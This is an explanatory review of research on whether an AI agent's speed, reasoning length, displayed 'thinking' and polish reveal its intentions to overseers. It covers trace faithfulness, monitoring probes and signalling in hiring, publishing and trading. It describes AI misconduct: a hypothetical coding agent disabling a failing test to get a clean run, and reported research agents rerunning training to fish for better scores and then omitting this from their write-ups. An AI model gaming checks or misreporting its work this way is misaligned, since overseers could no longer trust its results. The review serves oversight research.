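Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also had the most trouble with missing steps, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. An AI reviewer may therefore miss the same kind of problem as a human reviewer, which is a concern for a company that uses AI for most of its code review.

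The instructions make a large difference. In a comparison of three prompts, the detection rate for missing steps was 31% with a general request to look for errors, 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, and 90% with one that asked specifically about omissions. The first two prompts each led to false alarms on 20% of sound chains, and the third led to false alarms on half.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 chains, of which 100 have a missing step and the rest are sound. With the prompt describing the types of error, the reviewer would catch 79 of the 100 and raise 180 false alarms. With the prompt about omissions, the reviewer would catch 90 and raise 450 false alarms. The team would have to investigate 270 more false alarms to find 11 more omissions.

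The published rates for the models are broken down by type of error, not by tone, so they don't show whether confident wording affects a model reviewer as it affects people. There is better evidence about length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two answers. The win rate of one model being tested rose from about 23% when it was told to write briefly to about 64% when it was told to write at length. Longer answers can be more useful, so this difference isn't all bias, but the researchers thought there was enough bias to justify a correction for length.

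People have a similar weakness. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

### A thinking pane that played no part in the answer

Chatbots that display their "thinking" give users something to read during the wait. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues asked 234 Americans to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. The chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion. Before each reply, two groups saw a pane showing a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds, which emphasised empathy for one group and expertise for the other. A third group saw no pane.

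The text in the pane had no role in producing the advice. The researchers used a separate prompt that asked GPT-4o to describe the chatbot's values and intentions but not its reply. They then generated the advice with the same prompt for all three groups.

| Average rating | Empathy pane | Expertise pane | No pane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
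| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no pane, the empathy pane significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness and warmth, and the expertise pane raised ratings of understanding and trust. Neither pane significantly affected ratings of competence.

In the comparison with the third group, either the pane's text or the delay it caused could have raised the ratings. The pane added five seconds before the advice appeared, and Cox and colleagues describe no matching wait for people who didn't see it. The delay is a realistic explanation because Tan and colleagues found that a longer wait alone can make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful.

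Both panes lasted five seconds, so comparing them avoids the problem. The chatbot seemed about 10 points out of 100 more emotionally responsive with the empathy pane than with the expertise pane, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). The wording therefore appears to have had some effect of its own.

In written comments, participants mentioned the chatbot's effort, deliberation and intentions. One person who saw the empathy pane thought the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances". Another, who saw the expertise pane, felt that it was "working for me to solve my problem". A participant who saw no pane complained of "minimal effort", although everyone's advice came from the same prompt. One participant wrote that seeing the thought process "did make its intentions clearer".

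That last participant was describing text the researchers had generated only for display. The real reasoning traces of AI systems may or may not be more informative, but the experiment shows that a display can make people feel they understand a system's intentions without giving them any information about how it produced its answer.

The comments are only suggestive, however. The researchers asked everyone how they felt about the chatbot's intention, and asked those who saw a pane how they felt while it was "thinking", so the questions may have prompted people to use these words. The intentions were also benign, and nobody had to judge whether the chatbot was concealing something.

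A few participants found the empathy fake or patronising, and one was irritated by the wait. Another said the expertise pane had led them to expect a personalised strategy, which made the basic advice more disappointing because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Visible effort can raise people's standards for the answer as well as their opinion of the system.

### Attributed mental states and trust

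If displays and polish make an AI seem to have a mind, people could trust it more or become more suspicious of it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which mental states they thought ChatGPT could have. In a separate task, they answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken an earlier test, and it was right only 62% of the time.

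When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched considerably more often. The intelligence ratings included planning, considering and deciding, which are close to deliberation. Those who thought it had more experience, meaning feelings such as happiness or fear, switched slightly less often.

Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported trusting its advice more generally (r = 0.25), but they weren't more likely to take its advice on the population questions (r = −0.10). Researchers who measure only stated trust could therefore misjudge how much people will rely on a system.

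The experiment is correlational, so it doesn't show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT causes people to follow its advice. People who already liked using it might have rated its intelligence higher. The task also gave participants no reason to suspect bad intentions. A reviewer who has found that an AI disabled a test might regard a capable planner as more dangerous than a clumsy one.

What people believe about AI minds also depends on how AI has been described to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, with 470 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions or remembering things.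 A second experiment nine months later, with 604 participants, produced the same result.

In that second experiment, people who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Two overseers could therefore react differently to the same output because of what they had watched beforehand. But the experiments measured only the general belief that a model can have intentions, not the belief that it intended a particular act.

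### Fast and polished at the same time

None of the experiments described so far varied speed and polish independently. With people, the combination can suggest something that neither cue suggests alone. A suspect who immediately gives a detailed, fluent account of the previous evening may sound rehearsed. The listener assumes that such an account takes time to prepare, and infers that the suspect prepared it before being asked.

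An observer might interpret a person's work in these four ways, though this table is a conjecture and not an experimental result.

| | Rough | Polished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Improvised | Prepared in advance |
| Slow | Struggled | Worked on carefully |

Inferring preparation from polish depends on polish being slow to produce. A language model can write fluent, well-formatted text as quickly as clumsy text, so a fast and polished change is weak evidence that the agent prepared anything. Whether overseers recognise this is an open empirical question. They might judge the AI as they would a person, out of habit, or they might expect every AI output to be fast and polished and draw no conclusion.

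An experiment that varied only speed could miss the effect altogether. Suppose reviewers rate premeditation from 1 to 7 and give these invented averages: 5 for a fast, polished change, 4 for a slow, polished one, 2 for a fast, rough one and 3 for a slow, rough one. Speed raises the rating by one point when the change is polished and lowers it by one point when it is rough. Averaged over both kinds of change, speed has no effect. Researchers would have to compare the effect of speed at each level of polish, which here differs by

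(5 − 4) − (2 − 3) = 2 points

A reviewer who correctly concludes that an output was prepared in advance still needs to find out how it was prepared. The agent could have reused a template, reproduced a pattern it learned in training or retrieved a stored answer, and none of these involves an intention to hide a failing test. Visitors to the French comparison site studied by Chen, Zhu and Zheng saw text prepared in advance whenever it reused a stored answer, but the site had no question about whether they thought anything had been planned.

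## Measurements of what speed, reasoning length and polish reveal about AI systems

Researchers have mostly tested what these cues reveal about AI systems by comparing how long a response took, or how much a model wrote, with how hard the problem was or whether the answer was correct. None of the studies below compared the speed or polish of agents that were concealing something with that of agents that were not, so they provide only indirect evidence about intention.

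### What determines the wait

Leaving aside network delays, the wait for a complete response is roughly

wait = time in queue + (prompt tokens ÷ reading speed) + (reasoning and answer tokens ÷ writing speed) + time running tools

A model can read the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its response one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Writing therefore takes up most of the response time when the response is long and the server is handling few other requests. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens. Switching on reasoning made some models more than ten times slower, partly because a model also writes each token more slowly as the text before it gets longer.

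Writing speed depends mainly on the model and the hardware. To write each token, the chips must read the model's active weights, which are numbers it learned in training. If these occupy 100 gigabytes and the chips can read 5,000 gigabytes a second (both figures are invented), a response can't grow faster than 50 tokens a second. Some services exceed this limit by having a small model draft a few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Predictable text passes the check more often, so boilerplate code can arrive faster than unusual code.

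Servers also batch requests, using each pass through the weights to generate the next token for many users at once. This is cheaper, but it can slow each response when the server is busy. Caching shortens the time spent reading the prompt. If a prompt opens with text the server has processed recently, such as the same project files, the server can reuse the stored results. A developer's second request may therefore start faster than the first, regardless of how difficult the request is.

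| Cause of delay | Does it depend on the content of the task? |
| --- | --- |
| Queue and batching | No, on other users |
| Hardware and model size | No |
| Reading the prompt | On its length, but not its difficulty |
| Caching | Only on whether the prompt repeats recent text |
| Number of tokens written | Yes, but also on the model's habits and settings |
| Running tools | Yes, for example on how long the tests take |
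| Effort setting | Only if the product chooses it by looking at the request |

The effort setting is a poor guide to how much a model will write. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two of OpenAI's open models at low, medium and high effort, and the average length of the reasoning trace hardly changed on arithmetic problems. They think the setting works as a cap, and that training fixes how much the model writes on each problem.

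Settings with the same label can also produce very different amounts of reasoning in different models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions designed to be easy for people. At the "xhigh" setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens per question and answered 97.8% correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852 and answered 96.8% correctly. Companies count these tokens differently, so the true ratio is uncertain, but at 100 tokens per second Astra's average would take about two seconds and Neon's more than a minute and a half.

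Users may never see most of the text a model generates. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running a model with reasoning switched on. The length of the visible answer is therefore a poor measure of how much the model wrote.

### How much a model can write in a short pause

Large models on ordinary graphics chips usually write tens to a few hundred tokens a second, and services on specialised chips can exceed 1,000. The table assumes that a token is three quarters of a word and that a person reads 250 words a minute.

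| Writing speed | Tokens in a two-second pause | Words | Time for a person to read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens per second | 50 | 38 | 9 seconds |
| 100 tokens per second | 200 | 150 | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 2,000 | 1,500 | 6 minutes |

Ten copies of an agent working in parallel could write ten times as much in the same pause.

In the refund case, suppose the 300 lines come to 3,000 tokens. At 25 tokens per second, a single copy of the agent would need two minutes to write them, so it must have been running faster than that to finish in 40 seconds. At 100 tokens per second, the lines take 30 seconds, and the agent can produce 900 tokens of reasoning in the nine seconds shown on the "thinking" timer. At 1,000 tokens per second, the lines take three seconds, and the agent can produce 9,000 tokens of reasoning in those nine seconds, which a person would need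 27 minutes to read. The reviewer who thought 40 seconds was too short for deliberation had unknowingly assumed a writing speed.

A short wait sets an upper limit on how much the agent wrote. Someone who knows that a service is slow can reasonably conclude that a two-second reply involved almost no written reasoning, but this doesn't rule out decisions the model made without writing anything down.

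### Plans that take no extra time

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. A pass that includes planning for a later word takes about as long as one that only produces a comma.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. They found that it planned ahead, though they had set out to show that it did not. Internal signals for possible rhyme words were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the signal for one word, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending.

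*What's the plan?* (2026) later tested this on more models with simpler methods. It divides such planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word, and in backward planning it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The researchers could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by altering a model's internal activity at the end of the first line. The paper reports the same effect when models answer questions and calls this planning a universal mechanism.

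Other studies found more limited evidence of planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could detect the coming rhyme from internal activity at the line break in three families of models, more clearly in larger ones. But when they swapped that activity to test whether the models relied on it, only Gemma-3-27B did. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that models sometimes choose "an" over "a" because they are about to write "accountant", but that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

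Choosing a rhyme a few words early is very different from planning to hide a failing test. But these results give no reason to think a model would need to write anything before making an edit as short as a skip marker.

An agent's choice may also depend on something that happened before the request arrived. A company might have given the agent a standing instruction never to hand over a change with a failing test, or training might have rewarded passing tests so consistently that the agent tends to disable any test it can't fix. In both cases the agent can skip the test without any delay that would reveal the cause. Such a disposition is more like the head start in the drift diffusion model than premeditation in the sense defined earlier, because the agent has formed no intention about this particular test.

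### Reasoning length and difficulty

The best evidence that a model's deliberation is informative comes from comparing its reasoning length with human response times. In a study described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem. They timed the people in milliseconds but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. Arithmetic needed the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids needed the most.

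For DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, Hu and Wang report an average correlation of 0.57 between reasoning length and human response time within a task, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across tasks the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven averages.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of a question correlated at 0.67 with how long people took to answer, so reading time could explain part of any match between human response times and the length of a model's reasoning. After the researchers corrected for this, the relationship remained strong for one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to dilemmas about which online posts to remove. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words,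 found no general match between the number of reasoning tokens and human response times, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more on the items that took people longer.

Hu and Wang describe an objection by Vankov and colleagues, who doubt that the match between trace length and human times means much. Vankov and colleagues found that models write long traces even for 2 + 2, and they suspect that length reflects a habit of verbosity learned in training. Hu and Wang reply that the models they tested wrote more for the harder version of an arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a general habit would not explain. They also cite work showing that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning still wrote long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. A long trace from such a model is therefore a weaker sign of a hard problem,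 even though it looks like careful thought.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

People who solve a difficult puzzle have often spent longer on it than those who fail, but reasoning models tend to produce longer traces when they fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data on the grid puzzles. On average, the models' failed attempts had traces about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, while people's failed attempts were about 8% shorter than their successful ones (both figures are calculated here from the published logarithms).

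Models could show this pattern only because hard puzzles are both long and easy to get wrong, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. People who solved it had spent longer than those who failed, but models that solved it had written less than those that failed. People may give up early when they see no way forward, while the models keep writing. The differences were in the same direction for intuitive reasoning. For problems about relations between objects, the models' result depended on the method of comparison, and each model had made only five to eight errors.

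Wang had only one attempt per model on each puzzle, but *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports results for two small models that each answered 150 maths problems ten times. When a model got the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others, its wrong answers were longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong reasoning trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks. An observer who takes a long wait as a sign of care, as people do with human colleagues, could therefore be trusting the model's worst answers. But the lengths of wrong and correct traces overlapped heavily, so length is an unreliable guide to any single response.

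Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well answer length predicts correctness across different tasks. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. Across eight open models, AUROC ranged from 76% to 97% on open-ended maths but only from 52% to 80% on multiple-choice questions. It fell by 8 to 22 percentage points in every model when Althoubi moved from one maths benchmark to four others. In most models, length weakened more than any other signal.

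On the original benchmark, output length predicted errors equally well in models with and without reasoning. Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" correlated with one model's errors only because longer outputs contain more of those words. Wang found more hedging in failed traces even after controlling for length, but only on the grid puzzles.

All of these studies measured how long a model reasoned without controlling the length. Researchers have to set the length to learn whether the extra reasoning itself causes errors. *Humanity's First Exam* and two other studies did something close to this, and the effect of extra reasoning varied by task.

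- Kelly and colleagues compared low and high effort on Gemini 4 Carbon. On their strictest test of consistency, high effort raised its score on maths and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%.
- *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) used questions that have no definite answer. Models correctly recognised this 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time when they had to reason at greatest length. On questions that did have an answer, performance hardly changed.
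- *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic. The researchers had to design new tasks to make accuracy fall.

Long reasoning is therefore often a sign that the problem was hard for the model, but it isn't necessarily why the model failed. In the refund case, a long trace would suggest that the agent had trouble with the fault. That trouble may make the agent more likely to lose track of a marker, but also more likely to take a shortcut, so the reviewer couldn't tell from the length alone which had happened.

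### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

A reviewer who can read the trace may not find the reason there. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an early test of this. The researchers added a hint to a question, found cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases.

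*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this kind of test to open-weight models. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and far more often in the reasoning trace than in the answer. Newer models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, so researchers have fewer cases to score.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved, put an error into one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

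| Problems | Model's usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model usually reached the right answer despite the error in its written steps. When Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic, 64.5% of continuations went wrong, though the three sets involved different kinds of error. The written steps seem to matter more when the model needs them. A second small model showed the same pattern, while a third, trained specifically for reasoning, followed the errors less often. These results don't show that the trace is a complete account, since an answer can depend on both the written steps and something unwritten.

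Jia and Mu conclude that the trace gives monitors no useful information on easy tasks, and that errors on hard tasks spread before a monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks seems too pessimistic for code review, where a reviewer can read the trace before accepting the change.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference between easy and hard questions in two much larger models. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer. On easy recall questions, the probe could predict the answer long before a monitor reading the reasoning trace could. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on a general knowledge benchmark and up to 30% on a difficult science one, with similar accuracy. Much of a model's visible "thinking" can therefore come after it has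 settled on its answer. But when the text showed the model backtracking or having a sudden insight, the probe usually showed a large change too, so those passages did reflect real uncertainty.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against relying on traces without checking them. Its survey of 1,000 recent papers found that 21.7% used traces as explanations in a way that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. It still recommends using traces for monitoring.

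A remark in the trace about skipping the test to get a clean run would be important evidence against the agent. Finding no such remark would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because adding a skip marker is so easy that the agent may not have needed to write about it. A plan to mislead the reviewer across dozens of changes would be harder to carry out without leaving some sign of it in the trace.

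### Polish and reliability

Polish might still be useful if more polished outputs were more often correct. Neither of the next two studies varied polish to test this directly, but in both, models produced fluent work that a reviewer could not rely on.

Kelly and colleagues tested how reliably models answer simple questions. They grouped their questions into 136 families of four close variants, for example by changing names or rearranging a picture. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

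| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors fell at random, its chance of 16 correct answers would be 0.956<sup>16</sup>, or about 49%. It did much better because its errors clustered on particular questions. On average across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A good answer is therefore limited evidence that the model will handle a near-identical request.

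These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly.

Wrong answers often contained no hedge. An AI judge checked them for expressions of doubt or alternative answers, and found these for 39% of the questions that Anthropic's models failed, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates but the same order of companies. Kelly and colleagues didn't label correct answers for hedging, so the data can't be used to tell whether a confident answer is more likely to be right. Comparing tone across companies would be misleading anyway, because one company's models may hedge routinely and another's rarely.

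Rerunning the model helps with errors that vary between runs, but less with those that repeat. Althoubi tested the same models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike. For one model on a maths benchmark, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. Several runs can therefore agree on the same wrong answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that in models that process images, reasoning also inflated a model's numerical confidence in its answer, because the trace had already moved towards that answer.

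Detailed research reports written by AI agents can mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable's method brought no improvement.

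The write-ups gave a different impression. Both described in detail methods that did little, and both barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out what a reader most needed to know.

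The transcripts revealed more than the write-ups. In them, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye still think it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A written statement of purpose is much better evidence of intent than polish or timing, but an overseer still has to decide whether it describes a stable aim.

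In the refund case too, the reviewer could learn more by checking the agent's summary against the log than by judging how well the agent wrote it.

### What each cue can support

| Cue | What it can indicate | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | The most the agent could have written | The overseer knows the writing speed, the tool time and the number of copies |
| Pace | Hardware and traffic, and sometimes how predictable the text is | The overseer can exclude tool time |
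| Reasoning length | How hard the problem was for the model, and a higher risk of error | Same model, settings and kind of task |
| Text of the trace | Reasons or plans that the model wrote down | The full text is available; silence counts for more when the task requires written reasoning |
| Fluency and detail | That the model can write well | No demonstrated link here with correctness or candour |
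| Confident tone | Unknown | Someone would have to measure it in correct answers as well as wrong ones |

In these studies, only the text of the trace has come close to revealing an intention. If a reviewer of the refund change could ask for one more piece of information, it should be the log between the test failing and the marker appearing. The nine seconds could be compared with the same agent's times on similar faults. An unusually long time would suggest that the fault was hard and give the reviewer a reason to check the rest of the refund code.

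## Records from trading, hiring, publishing and code review

Courts, employers, journals and software teams already judge automated or AI-assisted work partly by its timing or polish. Of the cases below, only the trading case was about intention. Employers were judging applicants' ability, journal reviewers were judging a paper's merit, and code reviewers were deciding whether to accept a change.

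### A trading program in court

In August 2011 the commodities trader Michael Coscia began using two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which a programmer had written to his instructions. A jury later convicted him of commodities fraud and spoofing, which US law defines as placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone trades on it. He received three years in prison. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal ruling that upheld the conviction, sets out the evidence.

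When Coscia wanted to sell slightly above the market price, his program placed a small order to sell at that price, then much larger orders to buy at rising prices just below it. These made demand look high. Once someone had bought what he was selling, the program cancelled the large orders. It then did the same in reverse to buy back at a lower price.

In one round with copper futures, the program placed its small order to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units) and its large orders to buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. After the five contracts sold, it placed an order to buy five at 32750 and large orders to sell 184 in total, at 32770 and then 32765. It bought the five and immediately cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained the smallest possible price step on five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated this tens of thousands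 of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that this was highly unusual, because traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

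Coscia's large orders were also unusually brief. According to a study presented at the trial, only 0.57% of them stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. But a single short-lived order would have been weak evidence that it came from a trader like Coscia. About 99% of his large orders closed within a second, and so did 35% of the other traders', which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If 5% of large orders came from traders like him, an order that closed within a second would have a 13% chance of being one of theirs. Coscia argued that because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, nothing measurable distinguished his intent from anyone else's.

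The prosecution could answer this because it had evidence of what Coscia wanted the programs to do. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park had designed the programs to cancel the large orders after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when the small orders had completely filled, or when a large order had partly filled. The last rule is the hardest to explain innocently, because a trader who wants to buy 50 contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw the order when someone starts selling to him. When regulators asked Coscia why the large orders had this rule and the small ones did not, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

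A reviewer in the refund case would have to rerun the agent to learn whether the skip marker would stay once the test passed, but Coscia's programs already contained an instruction to cancel the rest of a large order if it started to trade. Ripple used the same idea to distinguish spoofing from legal orders that traders often cancel. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, disappears unless someone fills it completely at once, but the trader who places it wants it to fill.

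Ripple relied on all the evidence of intent together, including the timing, the fill rates and Park's account of the design, and wrote that "no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing." The appeal court asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted on this evidence, so its opinion doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to speed.

The intent was Coscia's, so nobody at the trial needed to decide whether Quote Trader intended anything. The two-thirds of a second doesn't show how long Coscia had thought about the scheme, because he had settled on it before the program placed its first order. The refund case would be similar if a manager had told the agent to disable any test it couldn't fix. Without such an instruction, there may be no equivalent of Park, because a language model's habits come largely from training and nobody wrote a rule for when to skip a test.

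### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Economists have long thought that a good job application is informative partly because it takes work. In Michael Spence's theory of signalling, able applicants find that work easier, so they do more of it, which lets employers identify them. Language models can produce a polished letter with almost no work.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what this did to hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off tasks. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored the written proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they responded to the job, and proposals copied from a worker's earlier application lost their marks for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time each worker took between first opening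 the job post and applying, which the website recorded but employers couldn't see.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a clearly better proposal (by one standard deviation) | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point on the proposal | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |
| Change in that chance for doubling the time spent applying | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

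(The last row is calculated from the published coefficients, which allow for the proposal's score and the applicant's price, reputation and country.)

In the lens model's terms, a well-tailored proposal had lost almost all its validity as a predictor of good work, but employers' use of it had fallen by less than half, and they were still paying for it. The time an applicant spent was still informative, but employers couldn't see it.

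The website introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write were usually better tailored, even when Galdin and Silbert compared only proposals by the same worker. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

The figures on job quality cover only the people who were hired, 1,659 of them in the later period, and the employers who hired them also gave the star ratings. An employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal may have seen some other strength, which would make proposals look less informative than they are. Galdin and Silbert also simulated hiring when written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14%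 more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over eight months in 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many important words a letter shared with the job post. After the writing tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Applicants who wrote without the tool also got less credit for tailoring their letters, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters were which.

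Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the website and are harder to fake, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. That probably helps established workers and disadvantages newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so the lost information did no visible harm to the market in those months.

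Most workers submitted the tool's draft letters with little or no editing. For the same worker, each additional standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. The editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them.

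Field experiments support part of this account. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good letters written by people more highly.

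### Scientific manuscripts

Journal reviewers have a similar problem, since clear and sophisticated prose used to be a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) from three large archives. To find those written with AI help, they compared the words in each abstract with those people used before ChatGPT and those GPT-3.5 used when rewriting human abstracts.

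Researchers measured the complexity of preprints' writing by the length of sentences and words. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers that seemed to be written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 28,000 referee reports on the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

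Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. The reversal is good evidence that complex language stopped being a sign of quality, but it has other possible explanations. The measure of quality isn't fully independent of the writing, because editors and referees see the writing as well as the science. If some of them recognised AI prose and disliked it, papers containing it would do worse whatever their merit. Complex wording might also identify authors who relied most on the model, and their papers could be weaker for other reasons. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause, and that their method misses authors who edit AI text thoroughly.

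Reviewers also have more papers to read. Researchers who started using language models then posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, much as the employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on work histories.

### How often people accept agents' code

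Developers usually propose changes to a shared project by submitting a pull request, which someone has to accept, or "merge", before the change takes effect. Coding agents now submit large numbers of pull requests, and the public website GitHub records what happens to them.

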